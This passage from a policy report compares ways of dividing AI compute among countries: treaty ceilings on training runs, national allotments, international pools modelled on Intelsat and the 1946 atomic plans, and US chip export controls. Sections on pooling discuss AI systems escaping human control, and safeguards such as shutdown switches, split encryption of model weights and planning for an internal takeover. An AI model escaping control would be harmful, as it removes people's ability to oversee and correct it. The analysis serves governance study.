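| H100-equivalents | 15 million | 2 million |
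| Largest run the treaty allows | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Runs of that size its chips could do in a day | About 1,300 | About 170 |
| Time to do a run of 10^27 FLOP on a tenth of its chips, if the treaty collapsed | About 8 days | About 58 days |

These figures show relative capacity, not realistic schedules, because a developer could not efficiently spread one run across so many chips. Neither country may train a larger model than the other, but the United States could train seven and a half times as many models and run seven and a half times as many copies of them. If those copies write software, design weapons or do scientific research, the difference in power is large. If the agreement collapsed, the United States would also be seven weeks ahead on the first very large run. The figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would make the ratio five to one instead of seven and a half to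 one.

Capping how fast each copy of a system can run would not close the gap, because the country with more chips could still run more copies.

A national allotment would limit each country's total compute. If a treaty gave each country five million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to give up ten million and China could add three million. If it allotted compute in proportion to what each country had on the day of signing, it would make the American lead permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it in second place for good. A uniform ceiling is easier to draft, partly because every country accepts the same number and the treaty doesn't have to specify how large the American lead may be.

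An allotment could not replace the ceiling on training runs, though. A country with five million H100-equivalents that used a tenth of them for a 100-day run would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 4,000 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their main fear is that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, which could happen wherever it was trained, so moving chips from one country to another does not reduce the risk. Someone who mainly fears that one government will dominate the rest needs a limit on each country's total computing power instead.

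Nuclear diplomacy handled comparable tasks in separate agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that one treaty established the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, another addressed proliferation in 1970, and a third, START, came in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. START put numerical limits on American and Soviet arsenals, making it the closest of the three to a national allotment. States could similarly agree on a training ceiling first and negotiate national totals later.

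Waiting is risky because the total amount of compute affects safety as well as the balance of power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns about compute building up while a deal restricts its use. If the deal then broke down, developers could use all of that compute at once and set off a much faster intelligence explosion. Forethought considers this a minor drawback for anyone who already thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without a deal. But for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a compute shortage to slow AI down anyway, the deal could make matters much worse.

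An absolute ceiling on each country's stock would keep this reserve small, but fixed national shares would let it grow.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting each side disable the other's compute. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep working. Neither government seems likely to accept such terms. But if both did, chip ownership would become a poor measure of power, since a country with three-quarters of the world's chips could lose the use of them in a day.

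Plan A may also limit the growth of compute directly. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the scenario, describes a system in which governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. An auction can restrict total capacity without distributing it widely, because the richest bidders can buy most of the permits. To create national allotments, governments would have to divide the permits between countries before the auction.

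Equal allotments would not guarantee equal projects. In the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay about an earlier scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national effort, which therefore has 10% of the world total. The essay puts OpenAI's share at the time at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. A country with a fifth of America's compute could therefore have a project as large as OpenAI's. Under an equal split, a government that pooled its chips would be well ahead of one whose companies competed for them.

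### How a treaty reaches companies

A treaty of this kind places duties on governments, and each government then has to impose them on its companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires every member to make the banned activities a crime on its territory. The US Congress did so in a 1998 act, which set penalties and provided for international inspections of private chemical plants.

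To cap training runs, Congress could require a licence for every large data centre and make it a crime to exceed the limit. Belfield describes how existing rules on developers could grow into such a system. Companies would notify the government before a very large run, and later they might need its approval. They would protect their models from theft, report how their data centres used chips, and hand over finished models for independent tests. A government could bar companies that refused to comply from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield expects the rules to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check.

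Under an allotment, the government also has to divide its quota. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent. It limited each country's production and consumption of certain chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency then gave producers and importers tradable allowances based on their 1986 volumes.

If the United States had a quota of five million H100-equivalents and divided it in proportion to companies' existing holdings, Google, with a third of the American total, would receive about 1.7 million. It would have less compute but keep the same share of the domestic industry. The government could also auction the quota or give all of it to one favoured company. Without domestic caps, an agreement that spread compute evenly between countries could therefore leave it highly concentrated within each of them.

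Dependence on national law may also favour governments that ignore their own rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that American companies would largely obey a treaty because of the rule of law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. This is a strong objection to any treaty that trusts each country to police itself, as the simplest compute cap might. It has less force against Plan A and the draft by Scher and colleagues, because both are designed on the assumption that the other side will try to cheat, and both rely on mutual inspection to catch it.

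A government can limit its own compute without such a chain of legislation, licences and fines, because it made the promise itself. But a treaty that covered only commercial data centres, or exempted military ones, would leave the same gap as a domestic cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits large groups of chips outside monitored sites, whoever owns the chips. Under that wording, an army would have to let inspectors into its data centre, just as Google would.

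## The case for pooling compute in an international body

A ceiling or an allotment leaves each country's chips on its own territory, so a government that broke the agreement would still have its hardware. If pooling instead gave a jointly governed body the largest stock of frontier compute, no company or government could use that stock alone. For example, a president who wanted it for a secret weapons programme would first have to persuade the other members.

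Pooling would also give smaller countries access to machines they could never buy on their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it, though the cost of running it does. The paper projects that a leading compute cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. Ten countries that split the bill equally would pay about $2 billion each, and all ten could use the finished model.

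Proposals differ mainly in how they treat compute outside the pool. In an exclusive pool, the members ban frontier work anywhere else. In an additional pool, a group of countries combines its resources without restricting the leading powers' compute. In an allied partnership, several countries join a project that one of them runs.

### An exclusive pool

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Any country could join the consortium by treaty, and the United States and China might champion it with an initial group of supporters.

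Members would ban all other training runs above a threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, the same number as in the later draft by Scher and colleagues. Cloud companies would have to refuse larger jobs. Members would also stop exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

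MAGIC would occupy one very secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Its members would share scientific discoveries first and the profits from general-purpose systems later. Few of them would see the research itself, for security reasons. The proposal gives no formula for each country's payments or votes and does not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

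MAGIC could have a monopoly on large training runs without owning most of the world's chips. In the world of 100 units, it might own five while American companies kept 70 for running existing models and training small ones. If the United States then left, it could use those 70 units for a large run. Enforcement through cloud companies would also miss military data centres, so an exclusive pool could control state-backed compute only if members had to hand over their hardware or open all of it to inspection.

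### An additional pool

Abecassis and colleagues write for what they call AI bridge powers, which are countries with talent, data and some compute, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can rely on American or Chinese models, whose owners could copy its data or cut it off, or it can use less AI and fall behind. A joint project would give it a third choice.

Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and their rights to use the models would depend on how much they gave. This borrows from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, whose members contribute proportionally. Work would take place at a few core sites, so not every member would host one. Member states would oversee the managers, who would otherwise be free to act quickly, but the blueprint does not specify a voting rule. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run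 them centrally or release them openly.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several ideas, including laboratories devoted only to safety research or to socially useful applications. Belfield reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. He thinks the comparison is misleading for frontier AI. Rival states can share a particle accelerator because it has little military use, whereas an advanced model could be a strategic asset. This is less of a problem for a group of friendly middle-sized powers.

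Whether such a group could keep up is less certain. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched two H100s, the five would supply about a million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The partners would have to make up the difference with better methods and a focus on reliability. They might attract back some leading researchers, since 87 of the 100 most cited come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people with long careers in American laboratories, and it doesn't measure how many would move.

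An additional pool also does not limit anyone's computing power. If the European Union and the smaller holders combined their 10 units, the United States would still have 75. The pool would have to grow sixfold, to 60 units, to reduce the American share to half, even if the United States and China added no computing power. It would need American-designed chips to grow that much, and the US government could refuse to supply them.

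### A partnership led by one state

Belfield proposes a joint project of the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. The allies would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU members. China could not join. Governments and investors would share the cost. Allies could also contribute what the United States lacks, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce advanced chips.

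Belfield considers three ways to vote: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes partly weighted by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three, because each risks deadlock or the US being outvoted. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. The partners' power would come from being able to leave and take their money, engineers and chip-making equipment with them.

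The project would begin with a single pilot cluster. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. It would pass on older chips to licensed companies and public agencies in member countries. Users could access the models over the internet, or the licensed bodies could hold copies. The pool might therefore become nearly exclusive without any formal ban on rivals.

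Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommends a mixture of this plan and MAGIC. The United States would have 52% of the equity in an "Intelsat for AGI", and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. India, with a little over a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9%, too little for a board seat unless it also invested.

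| Proposal | Members | Contributions | Votes | Access to models | Compute outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country | No formula | No formula | Members share results and profits | Ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | Money, compute, data or staff | No formula | Scaled to contributions | No limit |
| Belfield | US, allies and companies | Money and resources | US decides, others advise | Online, or through licensed bodies | Newest chips go to the project first |
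| Forethought | Nine founders, then others | In proportion to equity | In proportion to equity, states only | Restricted online access for non-members in good standing | Approval for runs above 10^27 FLOP |

### Votes and money in Intelsat

Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces Intelsat's first rules, which gave each member ownership and votes in proportion to what it paid. The United States started with 61%, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each.

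Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of votes, which the United States held alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. At the opening quotas, the United States could pass these with Britain and France, but not with Britain alone, and with France and West Germany it fell 0.3 votes short. The other members could never pass one without the United States. Later members could hold no more than 17% between them, which kept the American share above 50%.

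Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, weakened the largest member. Each member now invested in proportion to its use of the satellites and received votes in proportion to its investment. But no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors. The cap applied only to votes, so a member could still own more than 40% of the network.

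A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, but needed three allies to block the second. On a board of 20, any 17 of the other members could therefore overrule it.

The United States accepted all this although it had the technology and money to build a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that American officials wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a network imposed by one country would have spoiled it. They also needed other countries to host ground stations. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent within five years, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after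 competitors appeared and the Cold War ended.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology when it needs something from its partners. It is weaker evidence that a pool can restrain governments, because armed forces built their own satellite systems outside it.

### The atomic plans of 1946

In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the consultants who wrote most of it. The plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries would still be able to do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

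The consultants doubted that inspection alone would be enough. A plant that makes fuel for electricity can also make material for a weapon, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. If the Authority were the only body allowed to run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The same argument supports an exclusive AI pool, because an inspector who found a large training run outside the pool would not have to work out what the model was for.

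The Authority's plants would have been spread across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would have alerted the world, and other countries would have had their own plants to respond with. The plan went further than MAGIC because the Authority would have owned the dangerous equipment and kept it from armies as well as companies.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, presented a revised version that June. It added swift punishment for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with atomic weapons banned and existing stocks destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto or to let a body with a Western majority own and inspect plants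 on Soviet territory. The UN commission approved the American approach at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan was an obstacle, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs. But better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon four years later. Intelsat's members could run satellites without their main rival, but an exclusive AI pool would need the rival to join, or at least to stop its own frontier work.

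### When one or two members control the vote

Suppose the countries in the 100-unit world pool all their compute. The United States contributes 75 units, China 15, the European Union 5 and five smaller members one each. If votes are proportional to contributions, the United States can pass any decision that needs a simple or two-thirds majority on its own.

An Intelsat-style cap would cut the American vote from 75% to 40% and divide the 35 points equally among the other seven members. China would then have 20%, the European Union 10% and the five smaller members 6% each.

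| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no cap | The US alone | The US |
| Two-thirds, no cap | The US alone | The US |
| Majority, 40% cap | The US with China; the US with any two others; the other seven without the US | Nobody |
| Two-thirds, 40% cap | The US with several others, such as China and the EU | The US |

With a cap and a majority rule, the two largest members can run the pool without the other six. A two-thirds rule prevents this but lets the United States block any decision. Intelsat's second route, approval by all but three members, would not transfer well to a board of eight, because the five smallest members could overrule the three largest while contributing only 5% of the compute.

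A less obvious weakness of Forethought's voting plan is that it could let the United States make every major decision alone. With 52% of the votes, the United States could already make ordinary decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just enough. But equity bought by companies carries no votes. If companies bought all 23% that is for sale, only the other 77% would carry votes, and the American 52% would become 67.5% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

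The proposal's main text prevents one country from gaining control by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in its appendix omits that condition, so a negotiator who copied the draft could accidentally give one country control.

Whether the power to pass decisions matters more than the power to block them depends on what happens when members disagree. If the pool needs a two-thirds vote to start a large training run, a blocking minority can prevent one. If a run continues until two-thirds vote to stop it, the same minority can keep it going despite signs of danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends formal checkpoints at which development stops unless developers show that it is safe to proceed.

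### The pool as a concentration of power

The main objection to an exclusive pool is that it would be the greatest concentration of compute in history. A government that dislikes one laboratory's conduct can now turn to another, and a researcher whose idea one company rejects can take it elsewhere. A world monopoly would remove those alternatives. Belfield admits that even his allied partnership would reduce frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralizing safety research might slow it down.

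Supporters argue that shared ownership is safer than having a single owner. A joint project has to tell its members when a training run will happen and how much compute it will use, which makes secret runs harder. Belfield argues that rivals would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would have to involve allies and companies in planning one. Abecassis and colleagues add that members' differing interests would make it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else.

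The location of the hardware matters because voting rules cannot stop soldiers from entering a data centre. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, where the American security services would guard them and the American government could therefore most easily seize them. A single MAGIC site would give everything to whoever captured it. Forethought would place half the compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the American government seized its half, it would have as much compute as all the other founders combined, and eight times as much as each of the other eight if they hosted equal amounts.

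That falls well short of the balance planned in 1946, so Forethought relies on two further protections. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

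These measures might make a seizure pointless if engineers who controlled the building could not bypass the switches. They would also let any one founder halt the project during a dispute. Spreading out the machines can also slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which distributing the training of a small model made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower.

Shared access is the weakest of the replies. A country that reaches the pool's models only over the internet depends on whoever runs the service, much as it may now depend on an American company. Its vote may protect it, but only if the vote is large enough to affect decisions. A copy of the model on its own servers would make it more independent, but would also give thieves another target. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it even with member countries, because some discoveries could make models outside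 the pool more powerful. Tighter security reduces what the smaller members gain by joining.

Whatever the balance of votes among states, the organisation's directors or engineers could still use the models for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this danger in a project run by the US government. She recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a new training run, emergency pauses that either staff or leaders can trigger, and a way for employees to dissent anonymously. She also wants plans ready for an attempted takeover from within. In an international body, the members would have to write the board's powers into the treaty, since one country's legislature could not bind the rest.

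With strong versions of these safeguards, an international pool would probably be safer than one government controlling the compute alone. The comparison with several competing companies is closer, because competition provides a check that no constitution fully replaces. If one country had most of the votes and hosted most of the machines, the pool would differ little from that country acting alone, except that its allies would pay part of the cost.

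### Exempting the pool from a ban

An exclusive pool also needs an exemption from the ban that creates it. People who want a ban because nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system see this as a contradiction. If a training run above the limit could produce a system that escapes control, it could do so in an international laboratory too. Guards and encryption protect the model from theft, but they may not stop it from harming people. An exemption might also weaken the ban, because governments will ask why their own scientists may not exceed the limit too. The plain compute-cap treaty, which Miotti helped to draft, does not mention an exempt consortium.

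Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC would not race. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build versions that are provably safe, and expand slowly only if it succeeded. Otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence. But even its first models would exceed the limit suggested for everyone else, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, 20 times that limit.

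The exemption makes more sense if much of the danger comes from competition. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. Replacing them with a single body that had the same 10% chance would remove about three-quarters of the risk. But Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a long enough lead to slow down later. If those larger runs raised the pool's chance of losing control above 41%, pooling would be riskier than leaving the five laboratories separate.

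## The case for one-sided limits that keep one group of countries ahead

A country can impose export controls on chips without the consent of rival governments, which a treaty or an exclusive pool would need. Supporters of one-sided limits want democracies to use these controls to stay well ahead in compute. They oppose equal shares even if China would accept them, because they think parity with an authoritarian state is more dangerous than a large lead for democracies.

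Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the countries where companies build data centres will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. An authoritarian government in the lead could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. The safety argument is that such governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so a race that they lead carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. If this is right, equal shares would move compute towards the government most likely to hide its failures.

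A lead also makes it easier to be cautious. A country two years ahead of its rival can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead, while a country level with its rival would fall behind.

The American lead in chips is shorter in time than its size suggests, however. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, notes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a model of a given ability about every eight months. Each chip therefore becomes 2.8 times as effective in a year. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China's stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold in a year, its effective compute would grow sevenfold, and it could match today's best American model in about a year. This assumes that China has the same algorithms as the United States and uses the same fraction of its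 chips for training.

The gap has sometimes been shorter. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little over four months after o1 came out. Egan replies that following is much cheaper than leading, and that a country with more chips can still run its models at a larger scale and do more of the experiments that lead to new methods. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. This is a good defence of the economic and military value of a lead, but a weaker one of the idea that a lead gives the United States years to be careful.

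Egan's strategy is to keep frontier AI training in the United States and its closest allies, and to supply other friendly countries with enough compute for work below the frontier. Those countries would then have less reason to buy from China.

Limits on a rival add no computing capacity at home, so the coalition also needs to build data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking of countries, largely because big projects move fastest there. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. They conclude that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure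 alone and that a coalition should pool its land, power, capital and supply chains.

### The Diffusion Framework

Export controls are the nearest thing to share caps on states that any government has tried. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later extended the controls to other countries. These early rules aimed to deny certain buyers the chips entirely. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit how many chips most countries could buy.

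The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

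| Group | Countries | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national quantity |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes, along with Macau | Licences normally refused |

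Each country in the middle group, whether India or Iceland, could install the same fixed number of chips over the whole period. This allotment of 50,000 H100s was about 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.5-fold each year, it would be only 0.04% two years later. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could receive up to double the allotment. Small buyers in these countries could also each import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

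A company based in a middle-group country could escape the national limit by becoming a "validated end user". It had to meet strict security standards, and its government needed an arrangement with the United States. The company then received its own allotment in each country where it operated. This allotment rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The bureau wanted to preserve a lead, so it chose numbers that would keep each company's largest possible cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

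Cloud companies based in partner countries could apply for a broader authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, provided they accepted limits on where they put their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed each company to place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The calculation included chips owned by a company's parents and subsidiaries, so Google, for example, could not have avoided the limits by moving chips into an affiliate.

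### How the country and company limits interacted

The two sets of limits worked separately. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that neither chips sent under the cloud companies' authorisation nor chips belonging to validated national companies counted towards the host country's allotment. The national limit therefore applied only to buyers with ordinary licences.

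The difference was large. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of cloud companies' fleets to show how many H100-equivalents India could have hosted at the end of 2025 if the Framework had been in force and each company had placed as many there as the rule allowed.

| Owner of the chips in India | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers with ordinary licences, together | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
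| One validated Indian company | Its own allotment at that date | 100,000 |
| Google | 7% of 5 million | 350,000 |
| Microsoft | 7% of 3.5 million | 245,000 |
| Amazon | 7% of 2.5 million | 175,000 |

India could have hosted 920,000 H100-equivalents, more than 18 times its national allotment, but three American companies would have owned 84% of them. The Framework limited who could control compute in India much more tightly than it limited the total amount there. A minister in Delhi might have welcomed the American data centres for the investment and faster services they would bring, but they would not have given India much independence.

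The imbalance would also have grown, because each cloud company's limit was a share of its fleet, while the national allotment was fixed until the end of 2027. If Google's fleet had grown to 2.5 times its size in a year, the amount it could place in India would have risen from 350,000 to 875,000, but ordinary Indian buyers would still have had only 50,000 to share.

Partner countries faced a milder version of the same problem. They had no national limit, but each authorised American company had to keep half of its computing power in the United States. Britain, Japan and the other 16 partners would have had to share the remaining half with the rest of the world. The rule therefore protected America's lead over its partners as well as the coalition's lead over China.

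### Repeal without a replacement

The Trump administration announced the end of the Framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told its enforcement officers to ignore the Framework, objecting that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

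The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, although many accounts treat that date as the repeal. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the Framework was legally in effect in May 2026. The department had tried to complete the repeal earlier that year. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. Commerce formally removed most of the Framework on 19 November 2026.

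The Framework was law for 22 months, but the government never enforced its main limits. It shows that officials can write numerical caps for most of the world's countries without a treaty, though it gives almost no evidence about whether countries would have stayed within them.

### A volume limit for sales to China

In January 2026 the US government eased its limits on some chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual refusal of license applications with case-by-case decisions for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

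The rule includes a limit that resembles a share cap. For each product, the total computing performance exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total delivered to American customers since the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to one million to China. China could therefore receive up to a third of the H200s sold to the two countries.

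The 50% limit applies separately to each qualifying chip, so it does not fix China's share of all compute. The calculation also ignores chips that China makes, smuggles or already owns. In the example, one million H200s would increase China's stock of about two million H100-equivalents by half. The H200 limit would stop rising once American customers eventually moved to newer chips and stopped buying it, but a seller that had not yet reached the limit could keep applying for licences.

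The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use. The bureau can refuse a licence even when an exporter meets every condition.

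Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain chips with similar specifications the day before the rule took effect. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers must pass through the United States, where the government can tax them. Earning money from a rival's purchases may make the government slower to restrict them.

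Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Egan also wants the United States to promote its technology abroad, but she would keep China from getting compute that could give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. They disagree partly about whether China's dependence on American chips outweighs the computing power it gains. That trade-off is much harder to defend for sales of half the American volume than for sales of a few thousand chips.

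### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Export limits can fail if smugglers take chips to China or if Chinese companies use chips that stay abroad. The Framework had already raised the concern about smuggling in January 2025, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that smuggled chips amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. If an H100-equivalent uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would equal over a million H100-equivalents. This is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 but well within Epoch's range.

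Smuggling on this scale weakens export controls but does not make them ineffective. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the United States has about seven and a half times as much compute as China, and would have about 11 times as much if China had no smuggled chips. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so controls are not the only cause of the gap, but Chinese companies would not need smuggled chips if they could legally buy all the chips they wanted.

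Rented compute is harder to count, because a Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet without moving any chips across a border. A cap that counted only chips inside China would miss this compute. One estimate puts the amount Chinese companies rent abroad at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, though the later figure is a projection and new restrictions could make it too high. Even the 2026 figure would give Chinese companies 50% more compute than China has on its own territory.

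The Framework had tried to deal with rentals by making large buyers in partner countries promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. When the government stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it issued guidance about the risks of letting Chinese developers use American chips, but it had no equivalent quantity limit for the next 18 months.

Nvidia reportedly required its overseas cloud partners to ensure that non-Chinese customers account for at least 51% of their use. This would stop a company from building a data centre solely for Chinese customers, but the owner of 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese developers, nearly as many as the Framework would have allowed all ordinary buyers in Brazil combined.

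The government introduced its own limit in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

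Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country. Running at half their top speed, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take four years.

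The nationality test depends on the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that share workloads count together towards the threshold, while other sites count separately. Chinese companies could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of 100 separate sites, which would be a poor way to train one large model but could be enough to serve many customers. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

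The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand; the stated reason is the risk of smuggling. Shipments to qualifying American-owned companies in those countries are exempt. Countries no longer have numerical allotments, but the government still treats a Malaysian data centre differently depending on whether its owner is Malaysian or American.

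The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let the government regulate remote use of rented chips directly, whereas the November rule works through licences for the chips.

### Objections from the countries left out

Governments in the middle group had no vote on the Framework, and American agencies planned to review their allotments every year. Poland's allotment was the same as that of any other middle-group country, even though Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were partners, so the rule divided a single market in which companies normally trade freely across borders.

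The bureau answered that people in these countries could still use the best models. The Framework placed no new restrictions on access over the internet, and a hospital in Warsaw does not need a frontier data centre to use an AI system. Countries could also double their allotments or host validated companies. These are good replies to a complaint about missing the benefits of AI, but much weaker against a government's fear that an American provider will cut it off.

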